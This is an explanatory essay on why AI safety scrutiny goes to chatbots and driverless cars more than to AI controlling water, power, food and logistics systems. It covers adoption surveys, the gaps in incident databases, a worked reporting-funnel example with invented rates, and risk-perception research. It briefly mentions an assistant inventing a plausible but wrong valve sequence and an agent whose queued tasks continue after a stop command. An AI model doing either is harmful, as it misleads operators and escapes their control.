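# Why safety scrutiny reaches high-profile AI uses before mundane infrastructure uses

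## How AI is used in infrastructure, and what counts as scrutiny

Most public argument about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) concerns chatbots, the large general-purpose models behind them, and driverless cars. AI is also used where few people see it, in water treatment plants, electricity control rooms, food warehouses and rail yards. Journalists, researchers and legislators have given the visible uses far more attention. To judge whether they were right, readers need some knowledge of what the less visible systems do, how common they are and who already checks them.

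Anyone with an internet connection can test a chatbot. A user who gets a dangerous or absurd answer can save it, post it and invite others to try the same question. *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, a summary of official statistics on data.europa.eu, reports that 32.7% of Europeans had used generative AI tools in the previous three months. By contrast, only the plant's staff and its supplier can observe a model that sets the chlorine dose at a water treatment works. If the dose drifts, people who receive only the treated water cannot tell that a model chose it, and they could not test the model even if they suspected it.

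A high-profile use is an AI use that the public encounters or reads about by name, such as a chatbot, a driverless car or a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time). A mundane infrastructure use is AI working inside a system that supplies water, power, food, transport or goods, usually out of sight of the people who depend on it. Many such systems count as critical infrastructure, meaning that their failure would seriously harm public safety, health or the economy. Legal lists of critical infrastructure differ by country, and the American list has 16 sectors.

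High-profile uses of AI are more visible than mundane ones, but visibility is a poor guide to how much people use something. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI* reports a survey in which only 36% of respondents realised that everyday products such as navigation apps contain AI. Related uses can also fall into different groups. A driverless car and a driverless vehicle that carries pallets across a warehouse do similar jobs, but only the car shares the road with voters and reporters. A utility that connects a famous language model to its maintenance records is putting a high-profile model to mundane use. A use can also move from one group to the other. Pipe forecasting could become high-profile within a week if newspapers traced a burst water main to a bad forecast.

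### Prediction, control and assistance

Operational technology is the computers, sensors and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers, as opposed to the office systems that handle email and billing. The US standards institute NIST defines it as "programmable systems or devices that interact with the physical environment". The US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other security agencies, representing seven countries in all, issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The guidance quotes NIST's definition and places AI uses on the Purdue model, a standard map of industrial networks. The model's levels run from sensors and valves (level 0) through local controllers, control-room systems and site-wide supervision (level 3) to business networks (levels 4 and 5). Predictive models typically work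 at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data sent up from the plant.

Prediction is the oldest and probably the least controversial use. A power grid, for example, has to match generation to consumption at every moment, so its operators decide hours or a day ahead which power stations to have ready. A model forecasts the load for each hour from past demand, weather forecasts and the calendar. A dispatcher can overrule the forecast, and reserve generation covers modest errors. If the forecast is far too low on a hot evening, the operator has to buy expensive power at short notice or, in the worst case, disconnect customers. A forecast that is too high mostly wastes fuel and money.

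Maintenance forecasts follow the same pattern. CISA describes a fictional case in which a model uses sensor data and repair records from an industrial generator to predict failures 30 days ahead, with the aim of cutting downtime by 25%. The only risk CISA names in this case is replacing good equipment too early. Missing a failure seems worse, because staff would keep relying on a machine that is about to stop. Water Online's trade article *How AI-Powered Predictive Maintenance Is Reducing Downtime In Water Treatment Plants* notes that the unexpected failure of a single large pump or chemical dosing unit can interrupt treatment.

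In optimisation and control, the model's output reaches the equipment. Water Online's *Carollo Engineers To Lead Full-Scale Application Of Machine Learning To Wastewater Disinfection* reports that the engineering firm Carollo is leading a Water Research Foundation project to test machine-learning control of chloramination at full scale. In chloramination, a plant adds chlorine, which combines with ammonia in the water to form disinfecting compounds called chloramines. The right dose changes with the flow and the ammonia level. Past a certain ratio of chlorine to ammonia, extra chlorine destroys chloramines, so a higher dose can leave less disinfectant. A controller for this job would typically read flow, ammonia and remaining chlorine, and set the dose at the chemical pump. Operators can switch to manual dosing, but until they do, an underdose lets pathogens through, while an overdose wastes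 chemicals and can harm life in the river that receives the water.

Some vendors go further. Water Online's *RLCore Unveils RLTune* (2026) announces a "continual learning" layer that adjusts a water plant alongside its existing controls. The announcement is evidence of little beyond the product being on sale. But continual learning would complicate any safety check, because the model running a year after installation would differ somewhat from the one engineers approved.

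The third kind of use is the language-model assistant or agent. An assistant draws on manuals, logs and sensor history to answer an operator's question with an explanation or a suggested step. An agent can also act, for instance by opening a work order. Water Online's *Human-AI Integration Is Redefining Digital Water Management Operations* describes such agents from the vendor Xylem Vue, which reserves certain critical decisions for human validation. An operator can ignore a bad suggestion only if he or she recognises it, so the danger is that the model invents something plausible, such as a valve sequence that appears in no manual. CISA says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. In November 2026, Gleb Tsipursky warned in Water Online's *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task* that halting an agent is not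 enough if the tasks it has already queued carry on.

This third kind is also the newest. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024), a Microsoft-funded workshop report from Georgetown University, found no explicit example of generative AI in operational technology. By September 2026, a Water Online column by water-sector practitioners, *AI Is Already Entering The Water Sector*, treated the connection of agents to critical infrastructure as a current concern. The 2024 finding is therefore out of date, though nobody seems to have counted the uses that have appeared since.

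Other uses in water, food and logistics differ mainly in who can intervene and how soon an error is noticeable. The entries below describe typical designs. The irrigation case is the least mature, because the prototype that Crichton and colleagues cite had not reached field tests.

| Use | What goes in | What comes out | Who can override it | What a wrong output does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
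| Pipe-failure forecasting (water) | Pipe age, material, soil, past breaks | Ranking of pipes by risk of bursting | Engineer who plans replacements | Crews dig up a sound pipe while a weak one bursts |
| Pump scheduling (water) | Tank levels, expected demand, power prices | Times and speeds for each pump | Control-room operator | Low pressure, or wasted energy |
| Irrigation (food) | Soil moisture, weather | Amount and timing of water | Farmer | Dry or waterlogged crops |
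| Camera inspection (food) | Images of items on a conveyor | Accept or reject | Line supervisor | Spoiled food passes, or good food goes to waste |
| Warehouse routing (logistics) | Orders, stock and vehicle positions | Routes for vehicles and staff | Floor supervisor | Late orders, chilled goods left out too long |

### Advice and automatic control

An AI model can advise operators, who then decide whether to act, or it can control equipment directly, leaving operators to notice problems and intervene. CISA urges caution with direct control because "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". It recommends limiting active control without a human in the loop and setting thresholds at which the plant falls back to conventional automation or manual operation.

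Real installations often fall somewhere in between. A model may choose a target, such as a chlorine level, for an ordinary controller to maintain, while fixed limits block any target outside a safe range. Such limits belong to functional safety, the discipline of showing that a control system will reach a safe state when parts of it fail. A wrong output may cost only money if good limits are in place but could injure people if there are none, so knowing only that a plant "uses AI for dosing" is little help in judging the risk.

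Advice from a model can also cause harm. CISA warns that operators who rely on a model can lose the manual skills they would need without it, and can miss what the model misses. False alarms also wear down their attention. Newton, in *Building The Augmented Operator*, sensibly tells utility managers to train staff who can question model outputs, but if staff accept every recommendation, the result is almost the same as automatic control. Staff also need time to question an output. A dispatcher has hours to do so with a demand forecast, but grid frequency can move dangerously within seconds, and CISA says vendors are now building frequency-prediction models into their devices.

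### How many businesses use AI, and for what

Official surveys give decent figures for AI use by sector. They are much weaker on control of equipment.

| Sector | Businesses using AI | Where and when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All sectors | 19.8% | US, May 2026 |
| Information | 39.7% | US, May 2026 |
| Finance and insurance | 33.9% | US, May 2026 |
| Retail trade | about 14% | US, May 2026 |
| All sectors | 20.0% | EU, 2025 |
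| Electricity and utilities | 34% | EU, 2025 |
| Transport and storage | generally below 12% | EU, 2025 |

The US figures come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), which draws on the bureau's survey of businesses every two weeks, and the European figures come from data.europa.eu. Businesses that handle goods lag in the US as well. Distribution Strategy Group's *Census Bureau Data Show Wholesale Trade Lagging National AI Adoption Rate* (2026) uses the same survey to report that wholesalers adopt AI more slowly than the economy as a whole. NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that agriculture, transportation and construction also lag.

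All of these numbers include office use. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services"; it now asks about "any business function". The Minneapolis Fed's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* reports that about 10% of firms answered yes to the older question in late 2025. About 18% answered yes to the newer one at nearly the same time, so most of the gap is probably due to wording. Even the 10% figure doesn't measure AI use in machinery, since banks and advertising agencies also produce services.

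A special supplement to the survey asked firms which functions they used AI for. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 52% of AI-using firms applied it to sales and marketing, 45% to strategy and business development and 41% to information technology. Firms were least likely to use it in distribution, production and sourcing. The survey leaves out farms, which is a serious gap for anyone interested in food, and only about 10% of the businesses contacted responded.

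The 34% figure for European electricity and utility companies looks like the best evidence of AI adoption in infrastructure, but it should be discounted in the same way, because a utility that summarises customer complaints with a language model counts as much as one that lets a model run its pumps. Across all EU sectors, the most common applications were text mining (about 12% of companies) and generating images, video or audio (10%).

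Surveys can also undercount AI use. CISA notes that some industrial devices now come with AI built in, so a manager might answer "no" in good faith while a model runs inside a controller on the plant floor. Counting firms also gives small and large ones equal weight. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, the American adoption rate rises from 18% to 32% when firms are weighted by employment. For infrastructure, a better weight would be exposure, meaning how many people, decisions or hours of operation are open to a given harm, because a single large water company can serve more people than thousands of small firms do.

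*AI Adoption in America*, by McElheran and colleagues, analyses a 2018 Census Bureau survey that asked 850,000 firms about specific technologies, including automated guided vehicles and machine vision. Fewer than 6% used any of the five technologies listed. No survey cited here covers whether AI can control equipment such as valves. Crichton and colleagues concluded in 2024 that it was unknown how many infrastructure operators used AI, or for what purposes. They found no current example in water-sector operational technology, but their government sources on water were dated. OpenMined, a non-profit that promotes its own privacy technology, asserts in *Moving Fast Doesn’t Have to Break Things* (2026) that operators are "widely deploying" high-risk uses, from pipeline management to railroads, but it gives no count. The evidence suggests that office use is common and that AI does control some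 equipment, though to an unknown extent.

### Five forms of scrutiny

Scrutiny means press coverage, research, outside testing, incident recording and legal duties directed at the safety of an AI use. An AI use is sometimes subject to some of these but not others.

Much of the press coverage of infrastructure AI appears in trade outlets such as Water Online, whose readers already work in the industry and whose articles often come from vendors. There is also research, such as the chloramination project, a full-scale trial of a kind that many chatbot features never get. But whether research counts as safety scrutiny depends on what it measures, and a trial that reports average chemical savings could reveal little about rare failures.

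Public chatbots and infrastructure AI differ most in outside testing, where someone independent of the developer and the operator tries to make the system fail. Anyone can try this on a public chatbot, but it can't be done responsibly on a working treatment plant, so a tester needs the owner's permission and a realistic replica, sometimes with physical controllers attached. The tester also lacks a suitable standard to test against. CISA observes that international technical standards for AI mostly suit office-type computer systems.

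For an AI incident to be recorded, someone has to recognise that a model played a part and have somewhere to report it. Crichton and colleagues found well-established channels for sharing information about cyberattacks on infrastructure, but no equivalent for AI. Participants in their workshop were unsure even what would count as an AI incident.

Legal duties follow a different pattern from press coverage and outside testing. CISA's guidance, issued in the names of nine agencies, is entirely voluntary, and OpenMined complains that American operators face no AI-specific minimum safety requirements. Yet a water company must meet limits on what leaves its plant whether a person, a fixed rule or a learned model sets the dose. A dosing model is therefore used under binding law, even though it gets almost no press coverage and no outside test of the model itself. A new chatbot feature can have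 thousands of users probing it on its first day without needing any regulator's approval.

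## What AI incident databases record and what they miss

Most of the public evidence on where AI has already done harm is in incident databases. An AI incident is an event that implicates an AI system in harm, and some databases also count near harm. These databases contain very little about waterworks, power grids or farms. This may be because AI rarely fails in such places or because its failures there rarely become public. Knowing how an event gets into a database helps in judging between these explanations.

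### How the two main databases collect incidents

The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, depends on volunteers to submit reports of AI failures through a web form. Most submissions are news articles, with some academic papers, legal filings and social media posts. An editor checks that each report describes an event in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did, then files it under an existing incident or opens a new one. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents, more than double the 657 that *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found in the database in May 2024.

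Few people submit incidents to the database. In 2024, according to Agarwal and Nene, four named people had submitted about half of them. The most common sources were general and technology news outlets, led by the Guardian, the Verge and the New York Times, and no trade publication for water, power or freight was near the top. By 2026 the database had 123 named contributors plus an unknown number of anonymous ones. Mengesha and colleagues found that most contributors submit what they happen to come across, though some run keyword searches, so the database partly reflects what its contributors read. It holds seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) suspect that this is partly because a small team of editors submitted many of the reports. One person who regularly submitted water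 engineering incidents could probably change the sector counts noticeably.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a more automated collection. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how it works. A commercial service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into an "event". The monitor retrieves only events with an AI-related tag, such as "machine learning", "self-driving car" or "facial recognition". A small language model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents (actual harm), hazards (plausible future harm) and unrelated news. The models then classify each article separately, and the monitor uses the majority label. About 1,000 AI-related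 events a day yield 10 to 30 entries, depending on which of the OECD's figures one uses.

The tagging step matters most for infrastructure. Driverless cars and facial recognition, two high-profile uses, have their own tags. A local story about a boil-water notice will get an AI tag only if the reporter knew AI was involved and mentioned it. Without the tag, the story reaches neither language model.

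Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD monitor. Counting only incidents, the monitor looks about six times as large as the AI Incident Database. Part of the difference comes from double counting. The monitor groups articles over a window of about four days, so a lawsuit or long feature that appears months later can be counted as a second incident. It also picks up trend pieces that describe no particular event. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) pooled both databases with a third, the AIAAIC Repository of AI incidents and controversies. Removing entries without actual harm and merging duplicates left 9,001 incidents from 2016 to September 2026, of which 6,129 came from the OECD monitor.

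One entry may describe a single crash while another covers thousands of cases, so the number of entries doesn't measure the amount of harm. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to estimate how many harmful chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm lay behind 12 entries for 2025. Their estimate ranged from 10,014 to 110,025 conversations, nearly all from two of the entries.

### Which sectors appear

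The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University produced the fullest public breakdown of AI incidents by sector. Its staff annotated nearly 300 incidents from the AI Incident Database between June 2022 and June 2024, then stopped. The counts below come from the database's *CSETv1 Charts*. The right-hand column includes only cases in which an identifiable victim was harmed and annotators could link that harm directly to an AI system's behaviour.

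| Sector where the AI was in use | All annotated incidents | Incidents that meet CSET's definition of AI harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information and communication | 82 | 59 |
| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 35 | 19 |
| Transportation and storage | 28 | 21 |
| Wholesale and retail trade | 20 | 13 |
| Law enforcement | 16 | 14 |
| Manufacturing | 3 | blank |
| Electricity, water supply, agriculture | no row | no row |

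The sector entries add up to 268. Because one incident can have several sectors, they represent at most 268 of the 1,460 incidents now in the database. The sample also wasn't random, as *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) notes, so the percentages can't be generalized to the rest of the database, and certainly not to incidents outside it.

A missing row could mean that annotators had no such option to choose. Most of CSET's sector names match the United Nations' standard list of industries, which has sections for agriculture, electricity and water supply, so CSET may have offered those options too. But CSET didn't copy the list exactly, since it added law enforcement and defence. Elsewhere on the same page, unused options appear as blank rows, which suggests that an unused "electricity" option would have appeared too. The missing rows are therefore weak evidence that annotators looked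 for such incidents and found none.

Better evidence comes from a separate question. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* shows that annotators had to record which critical infrastructure sectors, if any, an incident affected. Results are available from CSET's first round of coding, which covered about 100 incidents and used the US government's list of sectors, including energy, water and food. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* gives the five most frequent answers: transportation (10 incidents), healthcare (4), communications (2), government facilities (2) and information technology (1). Since the fifth most frequent answer had only one incident, energy, water and food can't have had more than one each, even though annotators could select them.

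Transport looks like the exception largely because it includes cars. In the first round, CSET placed 13 incidents in transportation and storage, and nine incidents in the whole sample had the tag "autonomous driving". If all nine were among the 13, cars made up about two-thirds of the transport figure. The second round has no such breakdown for its 28 transport incidents, but at the same ratio about 19 would involve cars, leaving about nine for trains, ships, warehouses and everything else. Other counts also include many car incidents. Agarwal and Nene list Tesla as the deployer in 39 incidents and Cruise, which ran driverless taxis, in 12. By March 2025, Richards and colleagues could identify 41 incidents as Tesla crashes.

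Databases that use other categories show a similar pattern. In May 2024 the AIAAIC Repository held 905 incidents. Media, entertainment, sport and the arts accounted for 21.3% of them, the automotive sector for 9.5%, and the seventh-largest sector for 3.9%. No infrastructure sector was in the top seven, so each accounted for at most 3.9%.

The OECD monitor has categories for agriculture and for energy, raw materials and utilities. *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) examined the monitor's American entries from January 2023 to August 2024. It found that future threats made up a larger share of entries in both categories than in the monitor as a whole, where they were about a quarter. Some of the monitor's infrastructure entries are therefore predictions. A few real cases exist. Richards and colleagues mention one in which an AI system failed to detect a decline in river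 water quality, though that case concerns protecting rivers, not supplying drinking water.

### How coverage moves between themes

News coverage changes from year to year, and the databases change with it. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's contents into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Some themes took a growing share of coverage, some took a shrinking share, and others came and went. A theme's share can shrink while its number of reports grows. If it falls from 10% of 100 reports to 5% of 400, its share halves but its number of reports doubles. A regulator can conclude from a shrinking share that journalists have found other subjects more pressing, but can conclude very little about whether the harm has become less common.

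*Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024), an earlier student analysis, used software to group the AI Incident Database's articles by topic. The results suggest that attention shifted from robots and self-driving cars, which dominated from 2015 to 2018, to broader social effects such as predictive policing by 2019, and then to ChatGPT, deepfakes and image generators from 2023. Self-driving cars were the only physical use to keep a clear cluster throughout. Reports fell in 2022 because the database took in fewer submissions that year, but a reader who knew only the totals might have concluded that AI had become safer.

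MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to classify the AI Incident Database's reports. Deepfake video generation is the most common purpose of the AI systems involved, and MIT classes about half of all incidents as intentional. A dosing model that drifts out of range is an accident, usually with no malicious actor and no video. The tracker also rates the severity of one incident at a time, so it barely captures harm that builds up in small amounts over many events, such as a pump schedule wasting a little energy every night.

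Most researchers who use these data acknowledge that they are skewed. Hoffmann writes that the AI Incident Database over-represents incidents that grab attention or fit current debates. Richards and colleagues add that it draws almost exclusively on English-language media, and that contributors submit only a small fraction of what the media report. Yet Hoffmann uses the same database to conclude that the risk of harm has so far had only a weak link to how capable a model is, because many incidents involve simple, single-purpose systems. The database is poorly suited to measuring this link because it misses most mundane failures. The finding may well be right, though, and the bias towards fashionable topics might even mean that it understates the role of simple systems.

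### The reporting funnel

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a database as a funnel with six filters. An incident has to pass all six, so a low pass rate at any one can keep a whole class of harm out of the database.

The first filter is detection, which requires that the harm occurs and that someone could notice it. A burst water main passes easily, but a slight underdose of disinfectant over several weeks may not, especially if the few people who fall ill blame something they ate. The second is attribution, which requires someone to recognise the harm as an AI failure. The third is recording, which requires that somebody creates a record and that the record survives. Plants should do well here because they routinely log sensor readings and operator actions, and they may well keep better records than a chatbot user who doesn't save the conversation.

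The fourth filter is disclosure: the record has to reach someone willing to report it. The database then has to capture the report, and a volunteer or news-monitoring service is much more likely to see a story in a national newspaper than a paragraph in a utility's annual report. The last filter is scope: the event has to fit the database's definition. This should rarely exclude a plant failure, because the AI Incident Database covers harm to people, property and the environment, and the OECD explicitly includes "disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure". An editor might still reject a case if it was unclear whether the controller was AI or ordinary automation.

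Attributing a bad outcome to AI is probably hard in a water treatment plant because there are so many other possible causes. If the chlorine level falls too low, the sensor may have drifted, the pump may have worn, the river may have changed after a storm, or an operator may have entered the wrong target. To blame the model, an investigator needs a log of what it recommended and a good estimate of what the plant would have done without it. If the AI came built into a device, the staff may not know there is a model to investigate. With a chatbot, the source is rarely in doubt because the harmful text is the AI's output and the user has a copy.

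The present databases make this problem worse, though better ones wouldn't solve it on their own. In a second paper, *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) compared the fields in the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository. Neither had a field for an incident's cause, its severity or the software version. They propose categories that would suit a utility, such as missed maintenance alerts and faulty smart meters. Without these fields and categories, an editor who received a good engineering report would have no standard place to put its most useful findings.

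Whether an incident becomes public depends partly on who holds the evidence and what they gain by sharing it. After a failure at a water treatment plant, the operator and perhaps the supplier hold the logs. Publishing them could invite lawsuits, embarrass a vendor or reveal details of a control system to attackers. If the plant broke a legal limit, the operator may have to notify its regulator, but it can report the chlorine reading without mentioning the software that set the dose. By contrast, a chatbot user or a bereaved family can go straight to a reporter or a court.

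Some evidence suggests that organisations seldom volunteer this information. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must tell investors about material risks. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents involving these companies with the filings each company made before and after the incident. Half of the incidents belonged to a type of risk that the company never disclosed, and the companies reported only 33 of the incidents (1.7%). Companies that had deployed someone else's AI had warned of the relevant type of risk before 24% of their incidents, compared with 58% for companies that had supplied the AI. A utility that buys a dosing model from a vendor is also deploying someone else's AI.

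The study is only indirect evidence about plants. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the matched incidents, and a company can reasonably leave an event out of its filings if it is too small to matter to investors. A city-owned waterworks doesn't file such reports. Direct requests for information haven't worked any better. Since 2023 the AI Incident Database's editors have tried to collect official responses from developers and deployers, but Richards and colleagues found that 97% of the reports tagged as responses didn't meet the database's own definition of one. If companies this closely watched disclose so little, the public record depends on outsiders who have evidence, and few outsiders have evidence of an incident inside a plant.

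Regulation, however, can make infrastructure failures more likely to be recorded. Mengesha and colleagues list regulated sectors among those whose incidents are more likely to enter a database, and give the example of a regulator investigating a fatal autonomous vehicle crash. Water and electricity are also heavily regulated. A mass poisoning or a regional blackout would almost certainly lead to an inquiry, which might identify the model's role. The funnel argument is therefore strongest for moderate failures that a plant can repair without outside help.

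### A worked example

A filter's pass rate is the share of the harms reaching it that get through. Nobody has measured the real pass rates, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that chatbots and plants each cause 10,000 harms.

| Filter | Chatbot pass rate | Chatbot harms left | Plant pass rate | Plant harms left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | 0.9 | 9,000 | 0.7 | 7,000 |
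| Attribution | 0.9 | 8,100 | 0.2 | 1,400 |
| Recording | 0.8 | 6,480 | 0.8 | 1,120 |
| Disclosure | 0.5 | 3,240 | 0.05 | 56 |
| Capture | 0.5 | 1,620 | 0.3 | about 17 |
| Scope | 1.0 | 1,620 | 0.9 | about 15 |

The database ends up with 1,620 chatbot incidents and about 15 plant incidents, a ratio of about 107 to 1, although the true numbers are equal. The largest difference at any single filter is tenfold, at disclosure. Attribution adds a factor of 4.5, so together the two account for a factor of 45. If plants had the chatbot's pass rates at those two filters, the other filters would still produce a ratio of about 2.4 to 1.

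The result depends heavily on the guesses. If a quarter of plant records reached someone willing to report them, instead of one in twenty, the ratio would fall to about 21 to 1. So we can't use the example to estimate how many plant failures are missing, but it shows that a few ordinary obstacles can produce a gap as large as the one in the sector counts without any cover-up.

### Few reports, few deployments or few failures

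Even if everything about the funnel is true, the databases may be roughly right about infrastructure. AI may control few plants, which would fit the low ranking of production among the uses that firms reported. Where AI does run equipment, it may do so safely because fixed limits block dangerous commands and operators can take over. The databases would then record few incidents because few occur, and more scrutiny would be wasted effort. This is a serious possibility, and the databases don't rule it out.

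The trouble is that a count mixes three quantities, as Mengesha and colleagues explain:

recorded incidents = exposure × harms per unit of exposure × share of harms that pass the funnel

The ratio of 107 to 1 in the example came entirely from the difference in pass rates. The same ratio would appear if pass rates and harm rates were equal but chatbots had 107 times the exposure, or if exposure and pass rates were equal but plants were 107 times safer. A mixture is more likely than any of these, such as ten times the exposure and about eleven times the pass rate. The ratio alone can't show how much each of the three factors contributes, and collecting more incidents in the same way would only make the ratio more precise.

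Even an empty record would prove little, because it could mean either that there were no failures or that hundreds went unrecorded. With the invented plant pass rates, about 0.15% of harms reach the database. If there had been 500 failures, the chance of finding no entry would be about 47%. It would take roughly 2,000 failures for that chance to fall to one in twenty, the usual threshold for calling a result surprising.

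Incident counts can differ widely from the underlying risk even where reporting is relatively good, as it is for chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues looked for incidents in which a chatbot encouraged American users towards suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold rise. Using company figures, the researchers estimated that the number of these harmful conversations rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, while the number in which users sought help with suicidal thoughts tripled from about 4 million to 12 million. On those estimates, total harm grew by about two-thirds and harm per conversation fell by nearly half. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures to every other chatbot, and the researchers put the probability that exposure rose while harm per conversation fell at only about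 59%. They could attempt the calculation because OpenAI had published the share of its users who show signs of suicidal planning.

There is little usage data for calculating an incident rate for plants, because the adoption surveys don't cover AI control of equipment. It is also unclear which unit would allow a fair comparison with chatbots, since a harmful conversation usually endangers one person, while an hour of bad chemical dosing can affect a whole town.

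## The explanation from risk perception: familiar hazards draw a weak response

Nobody has an incident rate for AI in infrastructure, but reporters, voters and legislators decide what to worry about without one. Since the 1970s, psychologists and sociologists have studied why some hazards cause alarm far out of proportion to the deaths they cause, while others kill people steadily and attract little interest. Their work offers an explanation of why a chatbot gets more scrutiny than a chlorine controller. It explains fairly convincingly how a hazard can escape notice, but it does less to show that any particular hazard deserves more notice than it gets.

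### From a risk event to a public response

The best-known account is the social amplification framework, which Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) set out in *The Social Amplification of Risk* to explain why events that experts rate as minor can have enormous social effects. One of their main examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. They thought the radiation it released was unlikely to kill anyone, yet the accident devastated the company that owned the plant, brought stricter regulation and increased public opposition to nuclear power. Social amplification is the strengthening of the public response to a risk, and social attenuation is its weakening.

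The process starts with a risk event, such as an accident, a discovery of pollution or a report of human exposure to a chemical. People receive signals about the event through direct experience or from someone else. Information from others passes through "stations": the scientists who assess the risk, the agencies and companies that manage it, the news media, activist groups, opinion leaders and circles of friends. People at each station take in only a fraction of the signals that reach them. They interpret that fraction, draw conclusions from it, judge it by their own values and discuss it with their peers before passing anything on.

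Members of the public then accept the risk, ignore it or act against it. Their response has secondary effects, such as lost sales, higher insurance costs, new regulation or a change in the physical danger, and these can set off further responses. Kasperson and colleagues give the example of Switzerland's recall of 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. French makers of the same cheese celebrated at first, but worldwide consumption then fell by more than 25%, which hurt their sales as well.

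Four features of the information affect the strength of the response: how much of it there is, whether credible people dispute it, how dramatic it is and what it symbolises. Suppose a chatbot encourages a teenager to harm himself. His parents can give the conversation to a reporter, who can print the worst lines. Psychologists, campaigners and the developer then disagree in public about who was at fault, which adds coverage and makes readers less sure that anyone understands the danger. On this account, the response should be larger than one victim would suggest and should spread to other companies' chatbots, much as happened with the French cheese.

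Suppose a model at a water treatment plant sets the disinfectant dose too low for six hours. An operator gets the first signal, a low chlorine reading, then raises the dose by hand and makes a note in the log. A supervisor reads the note and orders a sensor check. The regulator may receive a reading outside the legal limit, and a local reporter may receive a notice telling residents to boil their water. By then no one is talking about the model, even if nobody has hidden anything. The framework predicts little public response and few secondary effects, so managers at other plants that use the same product would feel no pressure to check it.

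Experts can also weaken a risk signal before it reaches the public. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed ethylene dibromide, a chemical that farmers used to fumigate soil and grain. The public was intensely worried about contaminated food and groundwater, and the agency concentrated on those two routes of exposure, although it knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source. According to Kasperson and colleagues, people therefore heard from the start about cancer risks from food and water but not from the air. Something similar could happen in AI research. If funders and reporters mostly ask about chatbots, researchers would publish mostly about chatbots, which would give reporters more to ask about. The case also shows that people can be alarmed about something as mundane as water while overlooking car exhaust.

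### Why people tolerate some serious hazards

Kasperson and colleagues give four examples of attenuation: indoor radon, smoking, driving without a seat belt, and aflatoxins in peanut butter. Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground and can cause lung cancer. Aflatoxins are highly carcinogenic poisons made by moulds. In 1988 experts regarded all four hazards as significant and well documented, but the public showed relatively little interest in them.

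All four occur in ordinary life, and direct experience of a hazard can be reassuring. Most car journeys end safely, so a driver's experience suggests that driving is safe. Experience with tap water probably has the same effect. Someone who has drunk it for 30 years without falling ill has good reason to trust the old treatment process, but that trust will carry over to a new process if nobody mentions the change. Infrastructure AI is a familiar hazard mainly in the sense that people know the service well, though they may know nothing about the model that now helps to run it.

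Kasperson and colleagues call attenuation indispensable because people meet too many risks each day to think about them all. Households don't have time to investigate every controller behind their water, electricity and groceries, so it is sensible to leave that job to utilities and their regulators, as long as they do it. Public indifference alone therefore isn't evidence that something has gone wrong. But it does remove one source of pressure on utilities and regulators, and it can give businesses more influence over the rules.

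A weak public response can do great harm when the people in charge also miss the signals. *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022) describes research by Cantor and colleagues on the American opioid crisis. Signs of danger grew before 2011, but the public response stayed muted, which allowed the problem to expand into a national health emergency. The case shows that a weak public response is poor evidence of a small risk. It differs from AI in infrastructure in an important way, because the opioid crisis produced a growing series of signals that researchers could find afterwards.

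### Dread, unfamiliarity and accidents as signals

*Perception of Risk* (1987), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, describes studies in which volunteers rated dozens of hazards on characteristics such as whether exposure is voluntary, whether the harm is delayed and whether science understands it. Many of these ratings rose and fell together, and factor analysis, a statistical method for finding such groupings, reduced them mainly to two factors. The first, dread, combines lack of control, fatal consequences, catastrophic potential and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. The second, unfamiliarity, which Slovic called "unknown risk", covers hazards that are new, unobservable, delayed in their effects and poorly understood by science or by the people exposed.

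The more lay people dreaded a hazard, the higher they tended to rate its overall risk and the more strictly they wanted it regulated, while experts' risk ratings followed expected deaths more closely. In one comparison of 30 activities and technologies, college students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts ranked it 20th. Experts ranked non-nuclear electric power ninth, but the students and League members ranked it 18th or 19th. This evidence is limited, decades old and about the whole electricity industry, but it is one of the few direct signs in this literature that lay people worry less than experts about an infrastructure service.

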